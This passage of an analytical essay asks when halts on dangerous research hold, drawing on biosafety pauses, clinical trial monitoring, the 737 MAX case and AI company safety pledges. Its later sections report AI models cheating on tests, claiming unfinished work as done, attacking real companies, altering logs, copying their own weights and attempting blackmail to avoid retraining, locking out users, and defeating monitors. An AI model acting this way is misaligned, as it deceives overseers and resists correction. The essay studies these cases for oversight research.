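| US funding, 2025 | President | Possible dangerous gain-of-function work | Other pathogen research | New policy, guidance and review body | 17 months so far |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Scientists, later US funders | Creating mirror organisms | Work on mirror molecules | Convincing evidence of safety | 22 months so far |

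People who study these cases often suggest that a halt is more likely when the research community is small, funders control the work, little is lost by waiting, the halt's scope is narrow and the conditions for ending it are defined. We can't test this properly with six halts alone, because we would also need similar warnings that nobody acted on. But the six can show which of these conditions are not necessary for a halt, and they offer some evidence about what makes halts last longer.

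All three voluntary halts occurred in fields where a few dozen people could speak for most of the experts. Governments could impose halts without such a group's agreement by withholding money, but this works only on people who need the money. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research, apart from work with certain listed pathogens and toxins. According to the 2026 policy, a complete stop would require legislation. The largest AI developers pay for their own research, so they resemble the private laboratories that the American halts mostly did not cover.

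Waiting did little harm in most of these cases, at least to those who decided. Gene-splicing laboratories stopped together in 1974, so none fell behind a rival. The exception was the 2025 suspension, which set tuberculosis researchers back a great deal but had little effect on the officials who ordered it. A halt can therefore happen despite serious harm, as long as the harm falls on someone other than the people deciding. An AI company's directors would be stopping their own product, so some of the harm would fall on them.

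Every halt except the one in 2025 had a fairly narrow scope. A broad halt covers work that few people fear, which leads to demands for exemptions. Even in the more limited suspension of 2014, nearly half the affected NIH projects eventually received exemptions.

Most halts with a stated end date ran well past it. The flu researchers' 60 days became a year, Cambridge's three months became seven, and the 120 days for the new federal policy became more than 14 months. Only the recombinant DNA pause ended about when its organisers intended. They had asked for a meeting early in 1975, and the scientists who ran it were eager to get back to work. The two halts that depended on a government writing a new policy have been the longest of those that stopped experiments already under way. We might expect a company that can end its own halt to end it quickly, and OpenAI's eleven-day pause in 2026 is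 consistent with that.

Of the four completed halts, one ended when scientists agreed on containment, another when a city adopted rules, a third when a discussion concluded and the fourth when a government set up a review panel. None ended because anyone had shown the research to be safe. Adamala and colleagues ask for much more, and a company that promised to resume only after proving its model aligned would be setting itself a similar standard. If the four halts are a guide, such a company would be under strong pressure to accept better monitoring instead.

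### Self-rule and lost research

Critics of Asilomar complain that the scientists who wanted to do the experiments also decided when the work was safe enough. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda, and treated the danger as a technical problem of containment, which biologists could solve themselves. By acting first, they may have prevented stricter laws. Congress debated several bills in 1977 but passed none. The Harvard Crimson reported that Harvard wanted federal standards to take precedence over local ones, largely because of its quarrel with the city of Cambridge.

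The scientists protected their power to regulate themselves, as some of them had intended. But they also publicised the danger when they could have kept quiet, and without their letter the Cambridge council might never have held a hearing. The council's review board is the best available check on their judgement. Its nine members, residents with nothing to gain from the experiments, reached much the same conclusion as the scientists at Asilomar and added only modest safeguards.

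Other critics object to the loss of useful work. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later regretted signing because the feared hazards never appeared. The pause was still reasonable, since the signatories could not have known this and seven months was a short time to spend finding out how to contain the experiments. Suspending research on a treatable disease for 18 months or more is harder to defend.

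The American Society for Microbiology made a wider case against the 2026 policy, warning that shutting down such broad categories of research would impede the country's response to future outbreaks (ASM, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who supports the ban, replies to this kind of argument in *Headwinds and harm*. He accepts that scientists must study dangerous natural viruses, but challenges his opponents to name one case where deliberately making a virus more dangerous helped to develop a test, drug or vaccine.

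That is a fair challenge to the ferret experiments, whose defenders mostly claim a less direct benefit, such as knowing which mutations to watch for in wild birds. But it doesn't justify stopping the antibody projects. Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls on risky pathogen research, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt precise criteria for what counts as dangerous. Berg's committee came close to that in 1974 with two short paragraphs describing the experiments it wanted to stop.

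## Do rules and powers set in advance make a halt more likely?

Berg's committee decided which experiments to stop only after its members had become alarmed. The organisers of a clinical trial usually agree beforehand who will monitor the results, how often, and roughly what would stop the trial. AI developers have adopted a similar idea in their safety policies, so how well it works in medicine is relevant here.

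### Committees that monitor trials

A large drug trial usually has a data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the outcome. While the trial runs, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who a placebo. At several points, the committee reviews how the two groups are doing and recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial. The sponsor makes the final decision, but a sponsor that rejected advice to stop would have to justify the decision to ethics committees and regulators.

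This removes several of the obstacles described earlier. The evidence goes straight to the committee instead of up through a line of managers, and its members have no earlier decision to defend.

Looking at the data repeatedly, however, makes it more likely that a chance difference will seem real. Statisticians measure the difference between two groups with *z*, which is the difference divided by its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance. If a drug does nothing, a single look gives a *z* beyond 1.96 in either direction 5% of the time, but the chance of this happening at least once in five looks is about 14%. A committee that stopped the first time it happened would often be reacting to chance.

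The O'Brien–Fleming boundary, published in 1979, keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5% by requiring very strong evidence to stop early. For five equally spaced looks, it requires the following.

| Look | *z* needed to stop | Chance of so large a difference at that look if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 2 | 3.23 | 1 in 800 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 1 in 120 |
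| 4 | 2.28 | 1 in 44 |
| 5 | 2.04 | 1 in 24 |

Committees use boundaries like this mainly to decide whether a drug's benefit is proven. They often accept weaker evidence of harm, because the burden of proof falls on the drug. Doctors will not adopt a new drug unless someone shows that it works, so once it looks more likely to hurt patients than to help them, there is little reason to expose more volunteers just to be certain. A committee that stopped for harm whenever *z* passed 1.96 in the harmful direction would wrongly stop about 7% of trials of harmless but useless drugs, which is a fairly small loss.

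The argument is weaker for a drug that doctors already prescribe. They may keep prescribing it unless the evidence of harm is strong enough to change their minds, so a committee that stops the trial too early could leave patients outside it at risk.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die than those who don't. In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppressed these beats, reasonably assuming that this would save lives. The American government's heart institute paid for a trial to test this. Its organisers thought harm so unlikely that they first planned to test only for benefit, but the monitoring committee added a boundary for harm.

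In April 1989, after patients had spent an average of ten months in the trial, the committee recommended stopping two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide. Fifty-six of the 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The institute accepted the advice and warned doctors. The third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial because it had not shown the same pattern, but in 1991 the organisers stopped testing it too. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine had died or suffered a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

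A simple calculation from the deaths in 1989 gives a *z* of about 3.9. That would not have crossed the O'Brien–Fleming boundary at the first of five looks, so a committee that required as much evidence to stop for harm as for benefit might have continued the trial. The committee also halted a treatment that many doctors believed in. But it had good evidence from a placebo group, everyone agreed that a death was a bad outcome, and the government institute it advised did not sell the drugs.

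Another committee saw similar evidence ten years later and let its trial continue. Merck was testing whether its painkiller Vioxx was easier on the stomach than an older drug, naproxen. According to documents that NPR reported in 2006, the committee learned in late 1999 that 79 of about 4,000 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. This gives a *z* of about 3.5. The trial had no placebo group, so the committee could not tell whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. It asked for a plan to analyse the heart results, and the trial ran to completion. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a monitoring committee recommended stopping a later, placebo-controlled trial.

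The difference between these two decisions suggests that an independent committee is most useful when someone has anticipated the kind of harm that appears. The organisers of the Vioxx trial had been thinking mainly about effects on the stomach. An AI company that writes stopping rules for biological weapons and hacking may likewise have no rule for what to do when a monitor detects signs of deception.

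Nobody has run the same trials without these committees, so it is hard to say how many halts they cause. In an experiment described earlier, students put less into a failing investment when it had to meet a minimum target fixed in advance, which supports the general idea that rules set in advance make a halt more likely.

### How many people have to agree?

A governing body also needs a voting rule, which affects how often it passes dangerous programmes and how often it blocks safe ones. Suppose three reviewers examine a programme independently, and each has a 20% chance of passing a dangerous programme and a 10% chance of blocking a safe one.

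| Approvals needed to continue | Chance of passing a dangerous programme | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Any one | 48.8% | 0.1% |

If all three must approve, a dangerous programme passes only if everyone makes a mistake (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but any one of them can block a safe programme by mistake. If a single approval is enough, any one of them can let a dangerous programme through by mistake, but a safe programme is blocked only if everyone makes a mistake.

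The best rule depends on how bad a catastrophe is compared with a halt. With a 25% chance of danger, a loss of 20 from a halt and a loss of 100 from a catastrophe, as in the first section, majority rule has an expected loss of 7.5, compared with 9.2 if approval must be unanimous and 14.8 if one approval is enough. Requiring unanimous approval becomes the best rule once a catastrophe is about nine times as bad as a halt. Someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction should therefore want each reviewer to have a veto, and should expect vetoes to stop many safe programmes.

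All these figures assume that the reviewers make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that one dangerous programme in ten has a fault that none of them can detect, perhaps because they all rely on the same test and the model recognises it. Each reviewer still passes 20% of dangerous programmes overall, but the chance that all three pass one rises from 0.8% to about 10%. Adding more reviewers who use the same methods would not reduce it below 10%, but adding one who uses a different method might.

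C. F. Larry Heimann applied this kind of reasoning to NASA in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993). He pointed out that the effect of duplicating parts of an organisation depends on how the parts connect, whereas earlier theorists had argued that duplication makes it more reliable. Requiring several offices to all approve a launch reduces the risk of an unsafe one but causes more needless delays, while letting any one of them approve it alone does the opposite. An agency under pressure over delays therefore has an incentive to remove checks, and may look more efficient until it has an accident.

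The senior NASA officials who approved the 1986 launch of *Challenger* never heard that engineers had objected to it, so their approval added no protection. Similarly, a board that learns about a model only through the chief executive is not an independent reviewer.

### The regulator that did not ground the 737 MAX

A governing body can have good evidence and full authority to order a halt and still not do so. On 29 October 2018, a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Faulty data from one sensor had led automatic software to push the nose down repeatedly. Nine days later, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond, but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a software fix.

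In early December, FAA staff estimated that without a correction the fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's estimated life of several decades. The agency let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day and European regulators the day after that, but the FAA waited until 13 March because it wanted evidence that the two accidents were linked. The MAX did not carry American passengers again until the end of 2020. A congressional committee made the FAA staff's estimate public in December 2019.

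The estimate of 15 crashes makes the FAA's choice look more reckless than it was. It covered a future fleet of thousands of aircraft, but fewer than 400 were in service, so far fewer crashes were expected in the few months before Boeing finished its work. Officials also believed that warning the pilots would remove most of the danger in the meantime. *AI 2027* describes the same kind of compromise, in which extra monitoring made continuing look better than stopping. The FAA apparently had no rule that an estimate this high would ground the aircraft, so its officials could decide whether the risk was tolerable after seeing the estimate.

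### A company that said no

In July 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked Sarepta Therapeutics to stop shipping Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that gradually destroys boys' muscles. Two teenagers had died of liver failure after receiving it, and a third patient had died after receiving a different Sarepta gene therapy in a trial.

Sarepta refused. It had already stopped treating patients who could no longer walk, a group that included both teenagers, and said it had found no new danger for those who could. The FDA could have moved to suspend the product's licence, but that would have been slower and the company could have contested it. Over the weekend Sarepta changed its mind, and on 21 July, three days after the request, it announced that it would pause all shipments. A week later the FDA allowed shipments to resume for patients who could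 walk.

Sarepta first refused the request, then complied. Its refusal seems to have been partly right, since the FDA's later restrictions kept the treatment available to boys who could walk. But the company had strong reasons to give way, because it depended on the FDA for every future product and its share price had already fallen by more than a third. AI developers don't need a regulator's approval to train their next model, so an official who asked one of them to stop would have much less influence.

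### A vote that lasted five days

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had undisputed legal power to do this. But more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many of them expected to sell shares soon at a price valuing the company at about $86 billion. On 21 November the company announced that Altman would return, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

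A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal concluded that the directors had acted within their authority and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. The dismissal was therefore not a safety halt, and staff who defended a popular chief executive might not defend a dangerous model. But the board could not carry out a decision that nearly all its employees rejected, particularly when it would not explain its reasons in detail. A board that halted a training run would need engineers to comply and investors to stay, and it would be in a stronger position if it had told both beforehand what would make it stop.

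### What AI companies have promised

Since 2024, most leading developers have published safety frameworks that describe how they will test for severe risks and respond to them. In the basic form, a company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain capability, and to pause if it can't provide them.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

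The wording about halts was especially loose. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could follow. None scored more than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. A monitoring committee with rules like these would have no set threshold for a halt and would only have to consider one.

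These scores warrant some caution because Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which had helped to design the standard they used, and because they scored what companies had written rather than what they did. A company might stop despite a vague policy, or break a precise one. Stelling and colleagues also accept that vagueness is partly justified while the science is immature. It is easy to write a threshold that later proves to measure the wrong thing.

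Some companies wrote explicit halts into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, provided for a halt to development if a model reached a "Critical" level of capability before the company had worked out adequate safeguards. It also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk the company could not reduce.

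In both documents, the trigger was mainly what a model could do, such as help someone make a biological weapon. A researcher with evidence of deception would have had trouble finding a clause that required anyone to act on it. Google DeepMind went further in September 2025 by adding thresholds for models that might undermine human control. But Stelling and colleagues found that plans across the industry for dealing with loss of control consisted mostly of open research directions.

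OpenAI offered a newer version of the conditional promise in November 2026. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes a statement in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed adjustable limits on how far AI may surpass people. A developer would have to show that it had controlled the risks at one level of capability before moving to the next. The first test would be whether people could see and understand what the model was doing. The statement leaves out what role governments would play and what would happen to a company that ignored the limits.

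### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, which committed it to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with one built around published safety goals and regular risk reports. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

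Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may be less safe. It also thought that a company acting alone could not meet some of the old policy's highest standards, such as protecting a model from theft by a hostile state. In the previous section's terms, Anthropic had concluded that *f*, the share of the danger that its own halt would remove, was too small and possibly negative.

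Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, told *Time* that he worried about what would replace the fixed thresholds. He suggested that danger could increase gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. NASA came to accept burned O-rings in this gradual way, which a fixed threshold is meant to prevent.

The condition about a lead also makes the policy much weaker than it sounds. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Unless Anthropic counts a few months as a significant lead, it would rarely have to pause. If it does, it could reasonably say so in advance and give a figure.

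In Anthropic's defence, a company that openly drops a promise it would not have kept gives outsiders a more accurate idea of what it will do. Anthropic also chose that autumn to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, but its current policy did not require it to.

Amodei (2026) makes a broader promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says he believes it is possible to build AI safely, but that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". He also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find out that it was wrong. This gap is serious because Amodei names no test result, probability or incident that would change his mind, whereas a monitoring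 committee knows what result would change its recommendation. Anthropic's executives would also have to conclude that they were wrong about their own product.

### What governments can stop

In September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent committee of its board responsible for the whole system.

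The board committee receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, which would help warnings reach the top. But the four commitments, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), require only that companies fix the problems they find, and do not mention stopping. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, so each company can choose its own auditor and standard.

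A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover models they use internally. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A vaguely worded framework is hard to break, so the law gives companies some reason to promise less. The fine is also tiny compared with the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News.

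The European Union has stronger powers over products. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, and to require them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise to continue developing a model only if its most serious risks are acceptable, but they decide for themselves whether those risks are acceptable. The EU can therefore stop a model from being sold in Europe more easily than it can stop a training run in California.

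In June 2026 Amodei asked the United States to go further, arguing that governments should require technical testing of the most advanced models, as the FAA does for aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks he wanted the tests to cover. The comparison supports testing before release, since the FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft. It is less reassuring about what happens after release, since the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying in the months between its two crashes.

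A narrower draft bill from Anthropic, leaked in October, would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). An alignment finding would seldom meet this test, because detecting deceptive reasoning with a probe does not produce an estimate of casualties.

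Amodei's November proposals would give the authorities two powers, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The authorities could block training and internal use, as well as release, after tests or audits showed an unacceptable risk, if they followed a clear procedure. They could also block any model above a certain level of capability that lacked the safeguards required at that level.

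The first power puts the burden of proof on officials, who must show that a particular model is too dangerous and may have only disputed evidence. The second puts it on the company, which must show that it has the required safeguards, so officials can stop it without proving that anything is wrong. The second would therefore probably lead to more halts, including more mistaken ones. UA.News reports that Amodei prefers the second power to limiting how much computing power companies may use. If it became law, it would also bind every American developer at once, which would remove much of Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge.

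He also proposes a compulsory wait of about 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. This halt would begin whether or not anyone was alarmed. Researchers would get time to study the model, and a manager who wanted more tests would not have to ask for a delay. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version.

Critics have attacked the proposals from both sides. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control. thezvi supports testing and audits but doubts they will have any force, because companies already test their models and can shape a risk report to suit themselves. From the other side, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary,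 complains that the only people qualified to audit AI companies belong to a small network with close ties to Anthropic.

That complaint wrongly treats personal connections as proof of control. But evaluators who trained together, use the same tests and hope to work at the same companies may make the same mistakes, in which case three of them would provide little more protection than one.

None of these powers exists in American law yet. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal AI legislation had largely stalled, and that this might change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though the White House could still oppose them.

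### Has anyone used the brake?

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a test of whether a company's power to stop is real. They would ask each company who can halt the training or use of a system, and accept an answer only if it names a person, gives the date the arrangement took effect, includes a number that outsiders can check, and cites a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. They call a power that nobody has ever used or tested "a claim, not a fact". They would rather a company admitted that it had never stopped anything than described its procedures.

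The committees that monitor clinical trials pass this test easily. Amodei's promise that Anthropic "would stop" has at most one of the four elements, a name. The nonprofit committee that can halt a release at OpenAI has a chair and a dated founding document, so outsiders could reasonably ask it how many releases it has delayed or changed.

Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against just counting stops, because a body could raise the number by halting harmless projects. They think the most informative figure is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. They also want each challenge recorded in writing before the decision, and they want challengers to be protected in the way that Toyota workers can stop the production line without punishment.

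Their evidence is mostly a comparison with fifty older mechanisms, from referees to banking supervision. They found that nearly all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. This is encouraging for a company thinking of going first, but the list includes only mechanisms that survived, and Anthropic's pledge to pause did not survive.

Stock exchanges provide one of the better examples of a halt rule set in advance. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% in a day, and they did so four times in March 2020. Nobody had to decide in the middle of a panic whether the fall was serious enough. The rule also stopped every trader at once, so nobody lost ground to a rival by obeying it, and everyone knew when trading would resume. An AI company that stops alone, without knowing for how long, gets neither benefit. Economists have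 worried that traders might rush to sell as prices approach the limit. A developer might similarly hurry to finish training before a threshold applied, or keep a model's test results just below it.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a design for a government-run AI project that could partly solve that problem. Staff would have to report a dangerous capability well before it reached the level that required a halt, so leaders would have time to prepare. Technical staff and leaders could each trigger an emergency pause, and the project would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or refuse the training of new models. Nobody has tried this design, and a government that had started the project to beat a rival might ignore the board.

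A company could test its power to stop by having a director order a halt to a training run without warning, while an outside observer recorded how long it took, who had to agree and whether any copies of the model kept running. The company would lose only a few hours of computing. The drill might show that nobody on duty knew how to carry out the order, or that it needed approval from the manager whose project it would stop. The directors would learn much less about whether they could keep a real halt in place for months, because staff who know that work will resume by the evening have no reason to threaten to resign.

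## Would an alignment finding be accepted as evidence of danger?

A stopping rule works only if the people who apply it can agree that its condition has been met. The committee that stopped two heart drugs in 1989 was counting deaths, and nobody disputed what counted as a death, while Thiokol's engineers had photographs of soot. People who receive an alignment finding, however, can disagree about what the model did, why it did it, and whether another model would do the same.

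### Why the evidence is easy to dispute

Researchers have no agreed measure of misalignment. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, describes models that claimed to have finished work they had skipped, played down problems and cheated on hard tasks. Many employees of AI companies thought current models were well aligned. Greenblatt partly attributes this difference to his unusually difficult tasks, whose results are hard to check. He also says it is not always clear whether a model is misaligned or just not capable enough, and he does not think these models had coherent hostile goals.

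Evaluators can count bad behaviour, but they have not agreed what the counts mean. Thezvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat on its tests 7.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6%. The heart-drug committee could compare patients on the drug with patients on a placebo. Evaluators have no similar baseline because there is no model that everyone accepts as aligned, so they can rank these two models but can't say whether 7.8% is alarming.

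A transcript does not settle what a model intended, either. *Misalignment classifiers* gives the example of a wrong answer, which could be deception or a mistake. A model that does badly on a test of dangerous abilities may lack them or be hiding them.

Good behaviour is ambiguous too, because a capable model may recognise the test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, treats this as a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the evidence could distinguish between the possible explanations. Suppose an aligned model always passes a test, while a misaligned one passes only when it recognises the test, which it does 95% of the time. A pass then lowers the estimated probability of misalignment from, say, 10% to about 9.5%. Running similar tests may add little, since a model that recognises one will probably recognise the others.

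Models can also mistake reality for a test. In 2026 Anthropic found that its models had attacked three real companies during cybersecurity exercises. thezvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* recounts that the models initially took the companies for part of the exercise. One model stopped when it realised its mistake, and the other two carried on. The first case looks more like an honest error than the others, but all three would look the same to someone who saw only the start of each attack.

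Fixing a model can make the evidence about its safety less reliable. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares contrast AI companies with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967. NASA's engineers traced the fire to its probable cause, a wire with worn insulation near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. They argue that an AI company instead retrains the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. If the behaviour then disappears from the tests, the fault may be gone, or the model may have learned not to show it during testing.

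Finally, an AI system, unlike a rubber seal, can interfere with the evidence about itself. Investigators from Redwood Research and METR found that OpenAI's agents had repeatedly tried to alter records of their actions during an attack in July 2026, mostly without success. The investigators relied on another OpenAI model to help read thousands of pages of transcripts. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes them admitting that they could not rule out that this model had misled them.

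### One staged test, two readings

In one test in Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, researchers led the model to believe that a hostile actor was about to retrain it. The model tried to steal and back up its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. In other staged tests, it attempted blackmail.

Yudkowsky and Soares count results like these among the warnings that should already have been enough. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* reports that critics thought such scenarios too contrived or simplistic to predict what models would do in the real world. A model trained on a great deal of fiction might simply continue the story when given a villain and an escape route.

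Both sides can accept the transcript and still disagree about how much it should change anyone's mind. Suppose a misaligned model would behave this way in 60% of such tests, and a harmless model playing a role would do so in 40%. The result is only 1.5 times likelier under misalignment, so it raises a 10% estimate that the model is misaligned to about 14%. A body whose threshold for stopping is 20% would continue. Three independent results of this strength would raise the estimate to 27%, but results from staged tests are seldom independent, because if role-playing explains one, it may well explain them all.

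Researchers can also exaggerate a danger by choosing which tests to publish. If a harmless model has a 2% chance of doing something shocking in each scenario, researchers who try 50 scenarios have a 64% chance of getting at least one shocking result. Greenblatt, who takes misalignment very seriously, has warned that with enough searching it may be possible to make any model look misaligned. A board that receives an alarming transcript should ask how many scenarios the researchers tried and how often the model behaved well. Misbehaviour in the first scenario tried is much stronger evidence than misbehaviour that appeared only in the fiftieth.

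People sometimes disagree about whether a behaviour is bad. In another set of tests, a Claude model that came across wrongdoing often locked users out of their systems and emailed the press and law enforcement. One reader at first thought this showed that the model cared about the world. Greenblatt thought developers should aim for models that may refuse a request but never try to subvert their users, because otherwise people could miss the signs of a dangerous model.

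### Would an escape attempt be enough?

Redwood Research once hoped that a developer that caught a model trying to escape would simply stop using it. Its *Catching AIs red-handed* describes this as a "catch-then-shut-down plan". The group thought developers might plausibly adopt the plan, and recognised that some readers would think it absurdly little to ask.

In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, argued that even this might be too optimistic, and that catching a model trying to escape might not persuade its developer to slow down or withdraw the model. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* considers developers who knowingly keep using models that scheme against them, with or without a good reason.

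His doubt is reasonable even if the developer is honest. Executives could accept that the model tried to escape and still think the test provoked it, or that better monitoring will contain the next attempt. They might also accept that the model is dangerous and continue because they fear a rival more. More evidence about the attempt would help only with the belief that the test provoked it.

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, which Greenblatt published in April 2025, considers a different kind of evidence, drawn from a model's internals. Some researchers hope such evidence could expose a misaligned model even if it has never visibly done anything wrong. In Greenblatt's example, a well-tested tool reads a model's internals and reports that an action the model proposes would have terrible consequences, probably not by accident. If nobody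 can understand how the action would cause them, even after an explanation, he doubts that the people in charge would take any drastic step. He has the same doubt about a deception probe that responds more strongly when researchers offer the model a fake chance to escape. He argues that, to persuade enough people, the evidence must show behaviour that many of them can understand, and even that may not be sufficient.

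Greenblatt still sees several uses for internal readings. Researchers can use them to find a situation in which the model does something plainly bad, or to support one explanation of a bad act over another. Employees who trust the readings can take more precautions. A company could also promise in advance, perhaps in a binding contract, to act on a particular reading, so that researchers would not have to persuade anyone once it appeared.

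His argument rests more on judgement than on evidence, and one of his readers suggested testing it against past cases such as the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. That case counts somewhat against his argument. Nobody could see the ozone layer thinning, and governments acted on readings from instruments that few ministers could have explained. But scientists had been measuring ozone for decades and broadly agreed on how to measure it. Probes for deception are new and are known to raise false alarms, so a sceptical director has a better reason to doubt them. If researchers showed that a probe had correctly predicted bad behaviour many times, its readings alone might eventually persuade people.

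Convincing behavioural evidence may also become harder to find. Greenblatt notes that a very capable model could do harm too subtle for anyone to explain to a board, and a model that recognises tests may do nothing wrong in them. One reader replied on the Alignment Forum that if behaviour can't rule out scheming and internal evidence convinces few people, "the situation looks really rough".

### When alarms become old news

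Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to take less notice as warnings accumulate. They recall that around 2010 some people argued the world would surely pay attention if anyone saw an AI lie to its creators or try to escape. By August 2025 researchers had seen both in laboratories, and the response was "more or less, a collective shrug". Each result came in the least worrying form possible, from a model that misbehaved only occasionally, in an artificial setting, and was too weak to do much damage. They predict that a slightly more determined escape attempt won't be news, and that people will be used to such attempts by the time a more competent one follows.

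NASA's engineers got used to burned O-rings in a similar way, but they had to examine each new one, whereas the public can get used to reports about AI without examining anything. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that danger will grow in proportion to capability. In their comparison, an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, so there may be no moderate disaster to correct people's complacency.

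People might draw the wrong lesson even from a real disaster. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could argue that they needed to build better AI for defence. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that governments did not respond to the Covid-19 pandemic by banning the riskiest virus research, though many scientists thought a laboratory accident might have caused the pandemic. Their example became weaker in July 2026, when the United States banned federal funding for such research. The ban came more than six years after the pandemic began, which suggests that a warning may take effect slowly, once people who already wanted a ban have the power to impose one.

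### How the arguments fared in 2026

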